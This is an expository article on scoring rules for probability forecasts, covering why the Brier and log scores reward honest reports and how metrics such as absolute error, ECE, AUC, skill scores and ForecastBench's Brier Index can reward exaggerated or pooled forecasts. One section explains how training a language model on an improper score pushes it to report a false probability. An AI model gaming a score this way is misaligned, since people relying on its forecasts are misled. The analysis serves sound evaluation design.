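# Scoring AI forecasters so that honest probability reports are their best strategy

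## What makes a score reward honest probabilities?

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a forecaster's probability and the outcome that followed, and returns a number that grades the forecast. The best-known rule, the Brier score, dates from 1950 and was developed for weather forecasting. Economists and psychologists later used scoring rules to draw out people's beliefs, and public forecasting tournaments use them to grade entrants. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Researchers have also begun to use scoring rules to train language models.

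A forecaster, human or machine, whose pay, rank or training depends on a score has a reason to report whatever number scores best, and under some scores that isn't the probability it believes. Suppose it believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7, which is the number anyone planning around the weather would want to hear. Suppose also that its penalty is the absolute difference between its report and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. By its own estimate, its average penalty is 0.42 if it reports 0.7 and only 0.30 if it reports 1, so it scores best by reporting that rain is certain.

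Write p for the belief and q for the report. A rule for yes/no questions consists of two numbers for each possible report: S(q,1), the score if the event happens, and S(q,0), the score if it doesn't. A forecaster with belief p who reports q therefore expects

p·S(q,1) + (1−p)·S(q,0).

A scoring rule is *proper* if, whatever the forecaster believes, no report has a higher expected score than that belief. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score, and *improper* if, for some belief, a different report has a higher one. A rule can be proper without rewarding honesty. For example, a rule that pays every forecaster ten dollars whatever they report is proper, but honest forecasters earn no more than dishonest ones.

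Some writers treat scores as losses, where lower is better, and others as rewards, where higher is better, but the incentives are the same. Multiplying the score by a positive constant doesn't change them either. Adding an amount that depends only on the outcome also leaves them unchanged, because the forecaster's report can't affect that amount. Adding an amount that depends on the report, however, can make a proper rule improper.

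### The Brier score

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to fix a problem at the US Weather Bureau: a forecaster graded by an arbitrary system may start "hedging" or "playing the system", and forecast something other than what he thinks will occur. Brier wanted a score that could not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. For a yes/no event the score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, so the loss is (1−q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't. The expected loss is

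p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p − 2pq + q².

Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

p(1−p) + (q−p)².

The term p(1−p) comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the report doesn't affect it. The term (q−p)² is the expected loss added by misreporting. It is zero when q = p and positive everywhere else, so the Brier score is strictly proper. If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.21. Reporting 0.5 or 0.9 raises it to 0.25, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.30.

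Brier's own figures fit the formula. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2. In a worked example of ten actual forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who cannot tell one day from another does best by saying 0.3 every time, which scores 0.42. Saying 0.2 every time scores 0.44, and the extra 0.02 is twice the square of the 0.1 error. The actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19.

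### The log and spherical scores

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened: log q if it rains, log(1−q) if it doesn't. These are rewards, though never positive ones. To find what a misreport costs, subtract the expected reward of reporting q from the expected reward of reporting p:

p·log(p/q) + (1−p)·log((1−p)/(1−q)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, because log x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Inverting the fractions changes the sign of the whole expression. Applying the inequality to each logarithm then shows that the negated divergence is at most (q − p) + ((1−q) − (1−p)), which is zero. Equality requires q = p, so the log score is strictly proper too.

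The spherical score is less common. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, its reward is the probability it gave to what happened, divided by √(q² + (1−q)²). The belief and the report can be drawn as arrows with coordinates (p, 1−p) and (q, 1−q). The expected reward is the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is largest when they point the same way. Since each arrow's coordinates sum to one, this happens only when q = p.

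The table shows how much worse each report scores, on average, than the honest one when the forecaster's belief is 0.7. The rules use different units (the log column uses natural logarithms), so values can be compared only within a column.

| Report | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.040 | 0.154 | 0.033 |
| 0.99 | 0.084 | 0.778 | 0.059 |
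| 1 | 0.090 | infinite | 0.062 |

If a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives the best expected score under the Brier, log and spherical rules, but the rules penalize other reports differently. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.5 or 0.9 loses the same amount on average. Under the log score, 0.9 loses almost twice as much as 0.5, while under the spherical score it loses less. Only the log score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an outcome that occurs.

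### Where proper rules come from

All of these rules are built from a convex function of the probabilities (a curve that bends upwards, like a bowl). Every proper rule comes from such a function, and every such function yields a proper rule. John McCarthy published this result in 1956 for events with finitely many outcomes, and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2004) made Savage's version rigorous and extended the result to outcomes of any kind.

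*ExpEcon Methods* (Healy, 2026) uses a menu of bets to show economics students why a score can reward honest probabilities. First, the forecaster chooses between $100 if it rains and $100 if it doesn't. On a graph of expected winnings against the forecaster's probability of rain, the bet on rain is a straight line rising from $0 to $100, and the bet against rain is a straight line falling from $100 to $0. The forecaster picks the bet with the higher line at its own belief, so the choice reveals only which side of 0.5 the belief is on. A sure $75, added to the menu, is a flat line that is the highest of the three for beliefs between 0.25 and 0.75. The choice now reveals which of three ranges contains the belief, and adding more bets narrows the ranges.

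A scoring rule is a menu of this kind with one bet for every possible report. A forecaster who reports q scores S(q,1) if it rains and S(q,0) if it doesn't, so the line for q runs from height S(q,0) at the left edge of the graph to height S(q,1) at the right. The upper edge of any collection of straight lines is convex. Here that edge is G(p), the highest expected score that a forecaster with belief p can get from the menu. The rule is proper exactly when the line for each report q touches G at q, which makes it the tangent there. If a forecaster believes 0.7 but reports 0.9, their expected score is the height at 0.7 of the line that touches G at 0.9. That line is below G at 0.7, and the vertical gap is the expected score they lose by misreporting.

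The construction also works in reverse. Take any convex G, draw the tangent at q, and read off its heights at the two edges:

S(q,1) = G(q) + (1−q)·G′(q)
S(q,0) = G(q) − q·G′(q)

where G′ is the slope. Averaging these with weights p and 1−p gives G(q) + (p−q)·G′(q), the height of the tangent at p. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so no report can beat G(p), which is what honesty earns. If G has a straight stretch, all the reports along it share one line and tie, and the rule is proper without being strictly proper.

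The Brier score, with its sign flipped to make it a reward, comes from G(p) = −p(1−p). The log score comes from p·log p + (1−p)·log(1−p), and the spherical score from √(p² + (1−p)²). Anyone can make a new rule by choosing another strictly convex G. For example, G(p) = p³ is strictly convex between 0 and 1, and the recipe gives a reward of 3q² − 2q³ if the event happens and −2q³ if it doesn't. This rule treats high and low probabilities quite differently, but the best report for a belief of 0.7 is still 0.7.

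Proper rules differ in how much G, the expected score for an honest report, curves at each belief p. Reporting a slightly different probability q lowers the expected score by about half the curvature of G at p, times (q−p)². The Brier score has a curvature of 2 everywhere. The log score has a curvature of 1/(p(1−p)), which is 4 at even odds and about 101 at a belief of 0.99. Healy uses curvature to argue for the Brier score. If payments must stay between 0 and 1, the slope of G can only go from −1 to 1, so its total curvature is at most 2. The Brier score spreads that total evenly, so any other rule with the same payment limits must have a weaker incentive somewhere.

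Gneiting and Raftery, drawing on work by Mark Schervish, also interpret the curvature in terms of the decisions people make with a forecast. People act at different thresholds. One person might cancel a picnic at a 20% chance of rain, another only at 80%. A proper score is equivalent to a weighted total of the losses such people would suffer from wrong decisions, and the curvature is the weight on each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score puts far more weight on those near 0 and 1.

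All of this assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average score, but people paid in money often care about risk too. Suppose a forecaster receives one dollar minus the Brier loss and values money at its square root, a common way to model dislike of risk. If they believe the probability is 0.7, their best report is about 0.65, because a report closer to 0.5 makes the two possible payments more equal. Healy explains that one of Savage's remedies is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in dollars. Training that maximizes average reward has no risk aversion in its objective.

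### What "honest" means for a language model

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one believes. Nobody can simply look up what a language model believes, or be sure that it has beliefs. The paper points out that a developer who cannot read a model's beliefs cannot make the training objective depend on them directly. It defines an honest answer as the value that the agent considers most probable, so a forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.7 is honest if it answers "rain". If the forecaster is asked for a probability instead, the only honest answer is 0.7.

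Researchers have tried to measure honesty despite this. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asks a model the same question twice, once with a neutral prompt to elicit its belief and once with a prompt that pressures it to deceive. The model is honest if its statement under pressure matches its belief, and accurate if its belief matches the facts. Other work defines honesty without reference to beliefs. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), a model that reports 80% confidence is honest if its answer has an 80% chance of being correct, which the researchers estimate by sampling many answers to the same question. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) also uses only behaviour, checking whether a model holds back when it should, avoids flatly asserting falsehoods, and states confidence that tracks how often it is right.

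The behavioural approach is mostly enough for scoring forecasts. A trained model's "belief" can mean the best probability obtainable from what the model has been given. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 questions that the model cannot tell apart, and rain followed in 700 of them. The model gives the same probability for all of them, and the probability with the lowest average Brier loss is 0.7. Training shifts the model towards outputs that score better, and therefore towards 0.7. Waghmare and Ziegel state as a general theorem that a score is strictly proper if and only if the average loss is lowest exactly when the report for each input matches the true distribution of outcomes given that input.

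If the plain gap replaces the Brier loss, the same process shifts the model towards 1. The model needs no intention to deceive, or even a concept of honesty, because training selects the report that scores best, which here is a wrong probability. The model may or may not still carry a separate 0.7 internally. If it does, a MASK-style comparison of its report with its answer to a neutral prompt might expose the difference. If it doesn't, it will also answer 1 to the neutral prompt, so its statement will match its apparent belief and the wrong probability will pass as honest. The choice of score therefore matters even to someone who thinks talk of machine beliefs is confused.

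### What a proper score does not promise

A proper score makes reporting your actual belief the best strategy, but it doesn't ensure that the belief is a good one. Brier's forecaster with no skill, who says 0.3 every day because it rains on three days in ten, is honest but tells the wedding party almost nothing. The theorem just quoted is also relative to the model's input, so a model that never sees the weather map can at best learn the probability of rain for someone who hasn't seen it either.

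Motivating effort is a separate problem, which McCarthy recognized from the start. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described the 1956 paper as a puzzle about how to pay a weatherman so that he reports "his actual subjective probabilities" and also runs the experiments his employer would want, given what they cost him. Proper rules do reward information, because the expected score from honest reporting is a convex function of the forecaster's belief. Suppose a test would move a belief of 0.7 to either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal probability. The expected Brier loss falls from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. The test is therefore worth 0.04 to the forecaster, and an honest and sensible forecaster won't run it if it costs more than that. Larger payments help, but the choice of rule also matters. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that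 Incentivize Precision*, study an expert who must predict how a biased coin will land tomorrow and can flip it today for a fixed price per flip. They derive an index of how strongly each proper rule encourages the expert to keep flipping, and show that it varies between rules.

A proper score also doesn't guarantee that errors will be small. The penalty for reporting a number close to the right probability can be too small to give a person much reason to correct it or to have much effect in training. If the right probability is 0.1% and the report is 1%, ten times too high, the expected penalty is 0.00008 under the Brier score and about 0.007 under the log score, which is still small but some eighty times larger.

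All real forecasters make errors, and proper rules differ in which errors they penalize more. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that two proper rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. For example, the table above shows that when the true chance is 0.7, a model that always forecasts 0.5 and one that always forecasts 0.9 get the same Brier score, but the first gets a better log score and the second gets a better spherical score.

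## Which metrics in common use reward a dishonest forecast?

Papers and leaderboards often report other metrics alongside the Brier score or instead of it, and most of them are not strictly proper. Some are improper, and others are proper but not strictly so, because several reports tie with the honest one and the forecaster has no reason to prefer it.

### Absolute error and accuracy

Absolute error is the distance between the report and the outcome. A forecaster with belief p who reports q expects a loss of

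p(1−q) + (1−p)q = p + q(1−2p).

This expected loss is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is always at one end. Above a belief of one half the best report is 1, below it the best report is 0, and at exactly one half every report ties. In the earlier rain example, claiming certainty therefore gave an average loss of 0.30, while the honest 0.7 gave 0.42. The incentive to exaggerate is largest at beliefs of 0.75 and 0.25, where the extreme report cuts the expected loss from 0.375 to 0.25. *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (2013) warns weather forecasters of the same problem. Scoring a forecaster by the probability it gave to what happened, sometimes called the linear score, is the same rule with the sign flipped.

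Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, explain that absolute error rewards dishonest forecasts because forecasters minimize it, on average, by reporting the median of their belief. For a yes/no outcome, that median is a yes or a no rather than the probability they believe.

Asking more questions doesn't remove the incentive to round to 0 or 1, because the expected absolute error on each question is still linear in the reported probability. Absolute error can also rank forecasters wrongly. Suppose one forecaster can separate questions with a 90% chance from those with a 10% chance, and reports those probabilities. Another can only separate them into 85% and 15%, but rounds every report to 1 or 0. The better-informed forecaster has an expected absolute error of 0.18, which is worse than the 0.15 of the one who rounds. Their expected Brier scores,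 where lower is also better, are 0.09 and 0.15.

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the report fell on the right side of one half. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects an accuracy of 0.7 from any report above one half and 0.3 from any report below it. The honest report is among the best, so accuracy is proper, but 0.51 and 1 do just as well. In terms of the menu of bets, accuracy offers only a bet for the event and a bet against it, so the choice reveals which side of one half the belief is on and nothing more. A forecaster who said 51% for everything that happened and 49% for everything that didn't would have perfect accuracy and a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. If accuracy is the only training signal, nothing pulls a model's report towards 0.7 rather than 0.99. (Top-k accuracy, used when a question has many possible answers, is similarly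 blind to the numbers.)

### AUC

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the reports separate events that happened from events that didn't. Across all pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, AUC is the share in which the event that happened got the higher report, with ties counting half. Only the order of the reports matters, so dividing every probability by ten leaves AUC unchanged, which means it can't be strictly proper for probabilities.

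One might still expect it to reward an honest ordering. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, shows that it sometimes doesn't. Take four events, and a forecaster who believes that exactly one of these things will occur:

- the first two events happen and the others don't (probability 1/2);
- only the third happens (7/16);
- only the fourth happens (1/16).

The honest order puts the first two events level at the top, then the third, then the fourth. It gives an AUC of 1 in the first case, 1/3 in the second and 0 in the last, for an expected AUC of 31/48, or about 0.65. Moving the third event to the top gives 1/2, 1 and 0, for an expected 33/48, or about 0.69. The dishonest order scores higher because the number of pairs depends on the outcome. When two events happen there are four pairs, each worth a quarter of the score, and when one happens there are three,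 each worth a third. A forecaster therefore gains by ranking events higher if they would happen alone.

Byrne calls this example contrived and gives another that looks more like ordinary forecasting. A forecaster must rank 100 outcomes and considers two statistical models equally likely to be right. Ten of the outcomes share some feature. One model gives those ten a 40% chance each and the rest 50%, while the other gives them 95% and the rest 90%. The averages are 67.5% for the ten and 70% for the rest, so an honest forecaster ranks the ten lower. That ranking has an expected AUC of 0.496, compared with 0.504 for ranking the ten higher.

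AUC rewards the honest order if the forecaster regards the outcomes as independent or knows in advance how many events will happen. One Kaggle contest met the second condition by telling entrants that exactly half of 8,960 outcomes were positive. Independence is harder to satisfy, because it requires that no outcome carry any information about another, and questions about the same war or economy are plainly linked. But both of Byrne's counterexamples need strong dependence, and the gain from misordering in the second is only 0.008, so the incentive to misorder is probably small on most question sets. Counting the correctly ordered pairs without dividing by the number of pairs compared removes the incentive entirely.

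A larger weakness appears when questions resolve one after another and the benchmark computes a single AUC over all of them. A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can then get an AUC of 1 by always reporting a probability above those it gave to past events that didn't happen and below those it gave to past events that did. For example, it could report 0.5 on the first question, 0.25 on the second if the first event happens, and 0.375 on the third if the second event doesn't. Whatever the outcomes, every event that happens will have received a higher probability than every event that doesn't.

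### Calibration error

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other number. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the reports into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average report and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. With N forecasts in all, and n of them in a given bin, that is

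ECE = sum over bins of (n/N) · |share that happened − average report|.

Suppose a forecaster faces 100 independent questions and honestly reports a 90% chance for 50 of them and a 10% chance for the other 50. In the 90% group, 45 events should happen, but luck moves the count by about 1.7 on average, which is a gap of 0.033. The expected gap in the 10% group is the same, so that is also the forecaster's expected ECE. Now suppose it answers 50% to everything. All 100 questions land in one bin, where 50 events should happen and luck moves the count by about 2.4 on average, so the expected ECE is 0.024. The lie gets the lower, better score because an excess in one group often cancels a shortfall in the other when they share a bin. The Brier score, where lower is also better, favors honesty, with an expected score of 0.09 for the honest forecast and 0.25 for the lie.

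Honest forecasters score even worse when reports are finer. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, with a separate bin for each distinct report. An honest forecaster never repeats a number, so each bin holds one question and its gap is the distance between report and outcome. ECE then equals the mean absolute error, which is about 0.48 in expectation. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets about 0.04 on 100 questions. Even a constant report slightly off 0.5, which is miscalibrated, scores better than honest reports.

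The fault isn't special to ECE. Hartline and colleagues prove that under the calibration measures then known, replacing every report with the average report never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. Their own measure, averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), is an exception. It works as follows:

1. Pick a cut-off at random between 0 and 1, and split the reports into those below it and the rest.
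2. In each part, add up report minus outcome over all the questions, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of questions.
4. Average the result over all possible cut-offs.

The expected square of a total is the square of its mean plus its variance. Variances add for independent outcomes, so chance contributes the same amount however the reports divide the questions, and a forecaster gains nothing by pooling them. In the example with 100 questions, honest reports and a constant report of 0.5 both have an expected ATB of 0.0009. If the questions are instead drawn at random from a large pool with half of each kind, the expected ATB stays at 0.0009 for honest reports but rises to 0.0025 for the constant report.

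This repair assumes that the forecaster submits all its reports before seeing any outcome. A forecaster who sees outcomes along the way can misreport later to cancel chance errors in its earlier reports. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) retell an example of this in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, given here with numbers added. For 100 days the outcome is a fair coin flip, for the next 100 the forecaster knows the event won't happen, and for the last 100 it knows the event will. Suppose 56 of the coin flips come up "yes". An honest forecaster who said 0.5 on those days has a gap of 0.06 on them and an ECE of 0.02 overall. A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 on twelve of the days when it knows the event won't happen. Now 56 of its 112 reports of 0.5 came true, and its ECE is exactly zero, but its Brier score is 0.093, worse than the honest forecaster's 0.083.

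Gokul and colleagues prove that, for yes/no forecasts made in sequence, any measure whose error vanishes for calibrated forecasters but not for miscalibrated ones must sometimes reward a misreport. However, they also construct measures under which the advantage of lying shrinks almost exponentially as the number of questions grows. Any sizable incentive to misreport in practice therefore comes from using ECE, not from the limit they prove.

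Even a perfectly truthful calibration measure would not measure skill. With enough questions its error goes to zero for every calibrated forecaster, including one who knows nothing but the base rate. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, set out the classic way to see what is missing. Group the forecasts by the number reported. The Brier score is then the sum of two parts:

Brier = calibration + refinement.

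Calibration is the average squared gap between each report and the frequency of the event among forecasts with that report. Refinement is the average squared distance between the outcomes and those frequencies, and it is small when the forecaster has separated likely events from unlikely ones. In the 100-question example, setting luck aside, calibration is zero for both strategies, so the whole difference between 0.09 and 0.25 is refinement, which ECE does not measure. Foster and Hart extend this split to every proper rule. They also recall a 1998 result by Foster and Rakesh Vohra that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run against any sequence of outcomes. A procedure that uses no meteorology can do this, so a low calibration error is not evidence that a forecaster can predict rain.

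### Skill scores

A Brier score of 0.09 is excellent on hard questions and poor on questions where the event almost never happens. Weather forecasters therefore report a skill score, usually

1 − (forecaster's Brier score)/(baseline's Brier score),

where the baseline always forecasts the long-run frequency, known as climatology. A skill score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfection. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the ratio generally isn't, because the outcome affects the denominator too. *Kairosis* (2024), citing Gneiting and Raftery, notes that a skill score is strictly proper only if the baseline gets the same score whatever happens, which for a yes/no question requires a baseline of 0.5.

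The distortion is very large if someone computes the ratio for each question and then averages. Suppose it rains on 10% of days and a forecaster believes today's chance is 30%. If it stays dry, the baseline's loss is only 0.01, so dividing by it multiplies the forecaster's loss by 100. If it rains, the baseline's loss is 0.81, so dividing by it changes the forecaster's loss much less. The report that minimizes the expected ratio has odds equal to the odds of the belief times (c/(1−c))², where c is the baseline forecast. Here that report is about 0.005, and its expected skill is 0.63, compared with −5.5 for the honest report of 0.3.

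Dividing one average by another is much safer, but some distortion remains even when the baseline is the frequency in the outcomes being scored. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a Google DeepMind weather model, uses such a baseline, estimating the climatological probability from the evaluation set. If a forecaster believes that each of ten independent questions has a 30% chance, the best report on every question is about 0.27, excluding the rare cases where all ten outcomes are the same and the ratio is undefined. With 100 questions the best report is 0.296, and with the vast grids of a global weather model the difference from 0.3 is negligible unless the outcomes are strongly linked. A baseline taken from the test outcomes also relies on hindsight, because no forecaster knew the frequency for the period in advance. *QuantWeather* (2026), which presents a rainfall model, avoids this by taking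 its event thresholds and baseline probabilities from past observations, but the denominator still varies with the outcomes.

The simple remedy is to subtract the forecaster's score from the baseline's. The difference is strictly proper because the forecaster cannot affect the baseline's score. Robert Winkler proposed another remedy in 1994 after noting, as *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) recounts, that the percentage improvement over climatology is not a proper score. His score divides the improvement over the baseline by the largest improvement possible in the direction the forecaster moved. For a fixed baseline, the divisor has one value for all reports above the baseline and another for all reports below it, so forecasters still do best by reporting the probability they believe.

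*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) gives a version of the score that divides by the improvement the submitted report would have earned if the outcome had favored that report over the baseline. This version is not strictly proper, although the paper describes it that way. Every report above the baseline scores exactly 1 if the event happens, and the penalty if it doesn't happen shrinks as the report approaches the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5 and a belief of 0.7, the honest report has an expected score of 0.25, while a report of 0.51 has an expected score of 0.39.

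### The Brier Index and the difficulty adjustment

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks language models to forecast future events and compares them with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In March 2026 it replaced the Brier score as its headline number with

Brier Index = (1 − √(average Brier score)) × 100%.

The index gives 100% for perfect foresight, 50% for saying 50% every time, and 0% for being certain and wrong every time. Kučinskas and colleagues introduced it because a Brier score is in squared units, which few readers can interpret. They first wrote that the index was strictly proper, but withdrew the claim in an addendum of 5 March after two readers objected.

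On a single question the square root undoes the square, √((q−o)²) = |q−o| with o for the outcome, and the index is absolute error turned upside down. The order of operations therefore matters a great deal. Compare two forecasters on many questions with a true chance of 70%, one reporting 0.7 and the other 1:

| Where the square root is taken | Reports 0.7 | Reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| On the average (ForecastBench) | 54.2% | 45.2% |
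| On each question, then averaged | 58% | 70% |

ForecastBench takes the square root of the average Brier score. For any given set of outcomes, a lower average always gives a higher index, so the index ranks forecasters in the same order as the average Brier score. Maximising the expected index still gives a forecaster a slight reason to exaggerate. The square root flattens as the loss grows, so for the same average loss, a more variable loss has a smaller average root, and more extreme reports make the loss more variable. If a forecaster believes that each of a set of independent questions has a 0.7 chance of resolving yes, the best report is 1 for one or two questions, about 0.87 for three, 0.72 for ten and 0.702 for a hundred. ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions across many subjects, so the square root is harmless in practice.

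The index also includes a difficulty adjustment, because entrants who joined at different times answered different questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that for questions taken from prediction markets, difficulty is the market's own Brier score. For questions generated from datasets, a statistical model estimates one effect for each forecaster and one for each question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum post, worked through the public code for the market questions on the main leaderboard. The calculation is

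index = (1 − √(D + C)) × 100%,

where D is the average of the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, and C is the market's average Brier score over the whole pool. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 where the market scored 0.1003, so D is −0.0173. In August 2026 C was 0.0769. The sum is 0.0596, its root is 0.244, and the index is 75.6%.

Subtracting the market's score doesn't change the incentives, because the forecaster's report can't affect that score. The adjustment for dataset questions can affect them slightly, because a forecaster's own errors enter the estimate of a question's difficulty, but each of the hundreds of entrants has little weight in that estimate.

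Readers can still misinterpret the result, because C changes as questions resolve. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in four months although their forecasts and their D stayed the same. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026), Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, converted market-question indices of 80.3 for superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI back into Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. With August's value of C, the same two values of D would give 0.060 and 0.079, making the AI's error about a third larger. D is the number to compare because the gap in D is the same in both months.

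Another complaint about ForecastBench is that some models copy the market price in the prompt. Bastani and colleagues report that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Copied prices are poor evidence of the model's own judgment, but copying isn't misreporting in the sense used here. If the price is the best probability the model can obtain from what it was given, a proper score should reward the model for reporting it.

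### Verdicts, and who uses what

The last column gives the best report for a question on which the forecaster's belief is 0.7.

| Metric | Verdict | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, log score | Strictly proper | 0.7 |
| Absolute error, linear score | Improper | 1 |
| Accuracy | Proper, not strictly | Anything above 0.5 |
| AUC, independent outcomes or known number of events | Proper, not strictly | Any number that keeps the honest order |
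| AUC, other cases | Improper | Can require a false order |
| ECE | Improper | Often the average belief, on every question |
| ATB, all reports submitted in advance | Strictly proper for randomly drawn questions | 0.7 |
| Skill score averaged over questions, baseline 0.1 | Improper | 0.03 |
| Skill score from averages, baseline from the same outcomes | Improper, fades with more questions | 0.73 for ten questions, 0.704 for a hundred |
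| Baseline's Brier score minus the forecaster's | Strictly proper | 0.7 |
| Brier Index of each question, then averaged | Improper | 1 |
| Brier Index of the average | Improper, fades with more questions | 0.72 for ten questions, 0.702 for a hundred |

The headline metrics in AI forecasting research are mostly sound. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a developer of forecasting systems, lists the usual ones as the Brier score, sometimes the log score, and accuracy against a human crowd. ForecastBench's headline metric was at first the plain Brier score, was the difficulty-adjusted version by autumn 2025, and has been the Brier Index since March 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, republishes the adjusted index. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters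 on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, is based on the ForecastBench leaderboard. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes headline scores based on the log score, which the site rescales because users found always-negative numbers confusing.

Two projects from 2025, Prophet Arena and the AIA Forecaster, measure models against market prices. In a preprint, Vaticinus Research shows that subtracting the market's Brier score cannot change a ranking when everyone answers the same questions. In each of 25 ForecastBench rounds, the order matched the Brier order. To measure what information a model's forecasts add beyond the price, Vaticinus Research instead fits a statistical model that already contains the price and checks how much adding the forecasts improves it. For the language models tested, the improvement was close to zero.

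## How should a forecast over many possible outcomes be scored?

The scores discussed so far grade one probability for a yes/no event. Many questions, such as who will win an election or what the inflation rate will be, have more than two possible answers. For these, the forecaster reports a distribution, with a probability for every answer. Suppose a flu season is sure to peak in January, February or March, and a forecaster believes the probabilities are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

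### Questions with separate options

The many-option Brier score adds up the squared errors on all the options:

Brier = Σ (qₖ − oₖ)²,

where qₖ is the probability reported for option k, and oₖ is 1 for the option that happened and 0 for the rest. In the flu example an honest forecaster loses 0.375 if the peak comes in February and 0.875 if it comes in January or March, for an expected loss of 0.625. A forecaster who claims to be certain of February loses nothing if right and 2 if wrong, for an expected loss of 1. Each term in the sum is an ordinary yes/no Brier loss, so the total is strictly proper too. With two options it is twice the yes/no loss, as in Brier's own figures.

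The log score is still the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Its expected value here is −1.04 for the honest report and minus infinity for a report of certainty. *Additive Scoring Rules for Discrete Sample Spaces*, a paper on scoring several forecasts together, shows that the log score gives the same total whether a question is asked in stages or all at once. The forecaster gives a 0.75 chance that the peak won't come in January, and a 2/3 chance that it will then come in February rather than March. If it comes in February, the logs of these two probabilities add up to log 0.5, the score for the single three-way question. Under some other common rules, splitting the question can change which forecaster ranks first.

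Top-1 accuracy checks only whether the option with the highest probability happened, and top-k accuracy checks only whether the true option was among the k highest. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) proves that both are proper but far from strictly proper, because only the order of the probabilities matters. In the flu example, (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) and (0, 1, 0) have the same expected top-1 accuracy as the honest report.

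Their simulated epidemic shows that top-1 error can hide overconfidence. The task was to name the person who started an outbreak in a small social network, given who was infected later, and simulation supplied the true probability for each person. One overconfident estimate had a top-1 error rate of 0.719, the same as the true distribution, while a better-calibrated estimate had 0.876. The Brier score, where lower is also better, favored the better-calibrated estimate, at 0.841 against 0.944 for the overconfident one. The true distribution scored 0.826.

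Researchers often report several of these metrics at once. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoForesight, a system that writes questions from the day's news, forecasts the answers and learns from the outcomes. For option questions, the paper defines accuracy, the many-option Brier score, the log score (as a loss), ECE, and an AUC that measures whether confidence was higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Accuracy and the Brier score can rank systems differently. Among systems built on the language model Claude Opus 4.6, the agent software OpenClaw had the highest accuracy, 73.8% against 73.0% for EvoForesight's own forecaster, Branchus, but Branchus had the better Brier score, 0.331 against 0.351.

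Chen and colleagues also define a "tail" log loss, the average over the worst tenth of the questions. It is meant to expose disastrous forecasts, but it isn't proper. Suppose a forecaster is 70% confident on each of many two-option questions. About 30% of its answers will be wrong, so the worst tenth are all wrong answers, each with a loss of −ln 0.3, or 1.20. The forecaster can cut its tail loss to 0.69 by reporting 50% on every question instead. The reward defined for training Branchus is 1 if the top option happened and 0 otherwise. This is top-1 accuracy, which ignores the size of the probabilities.

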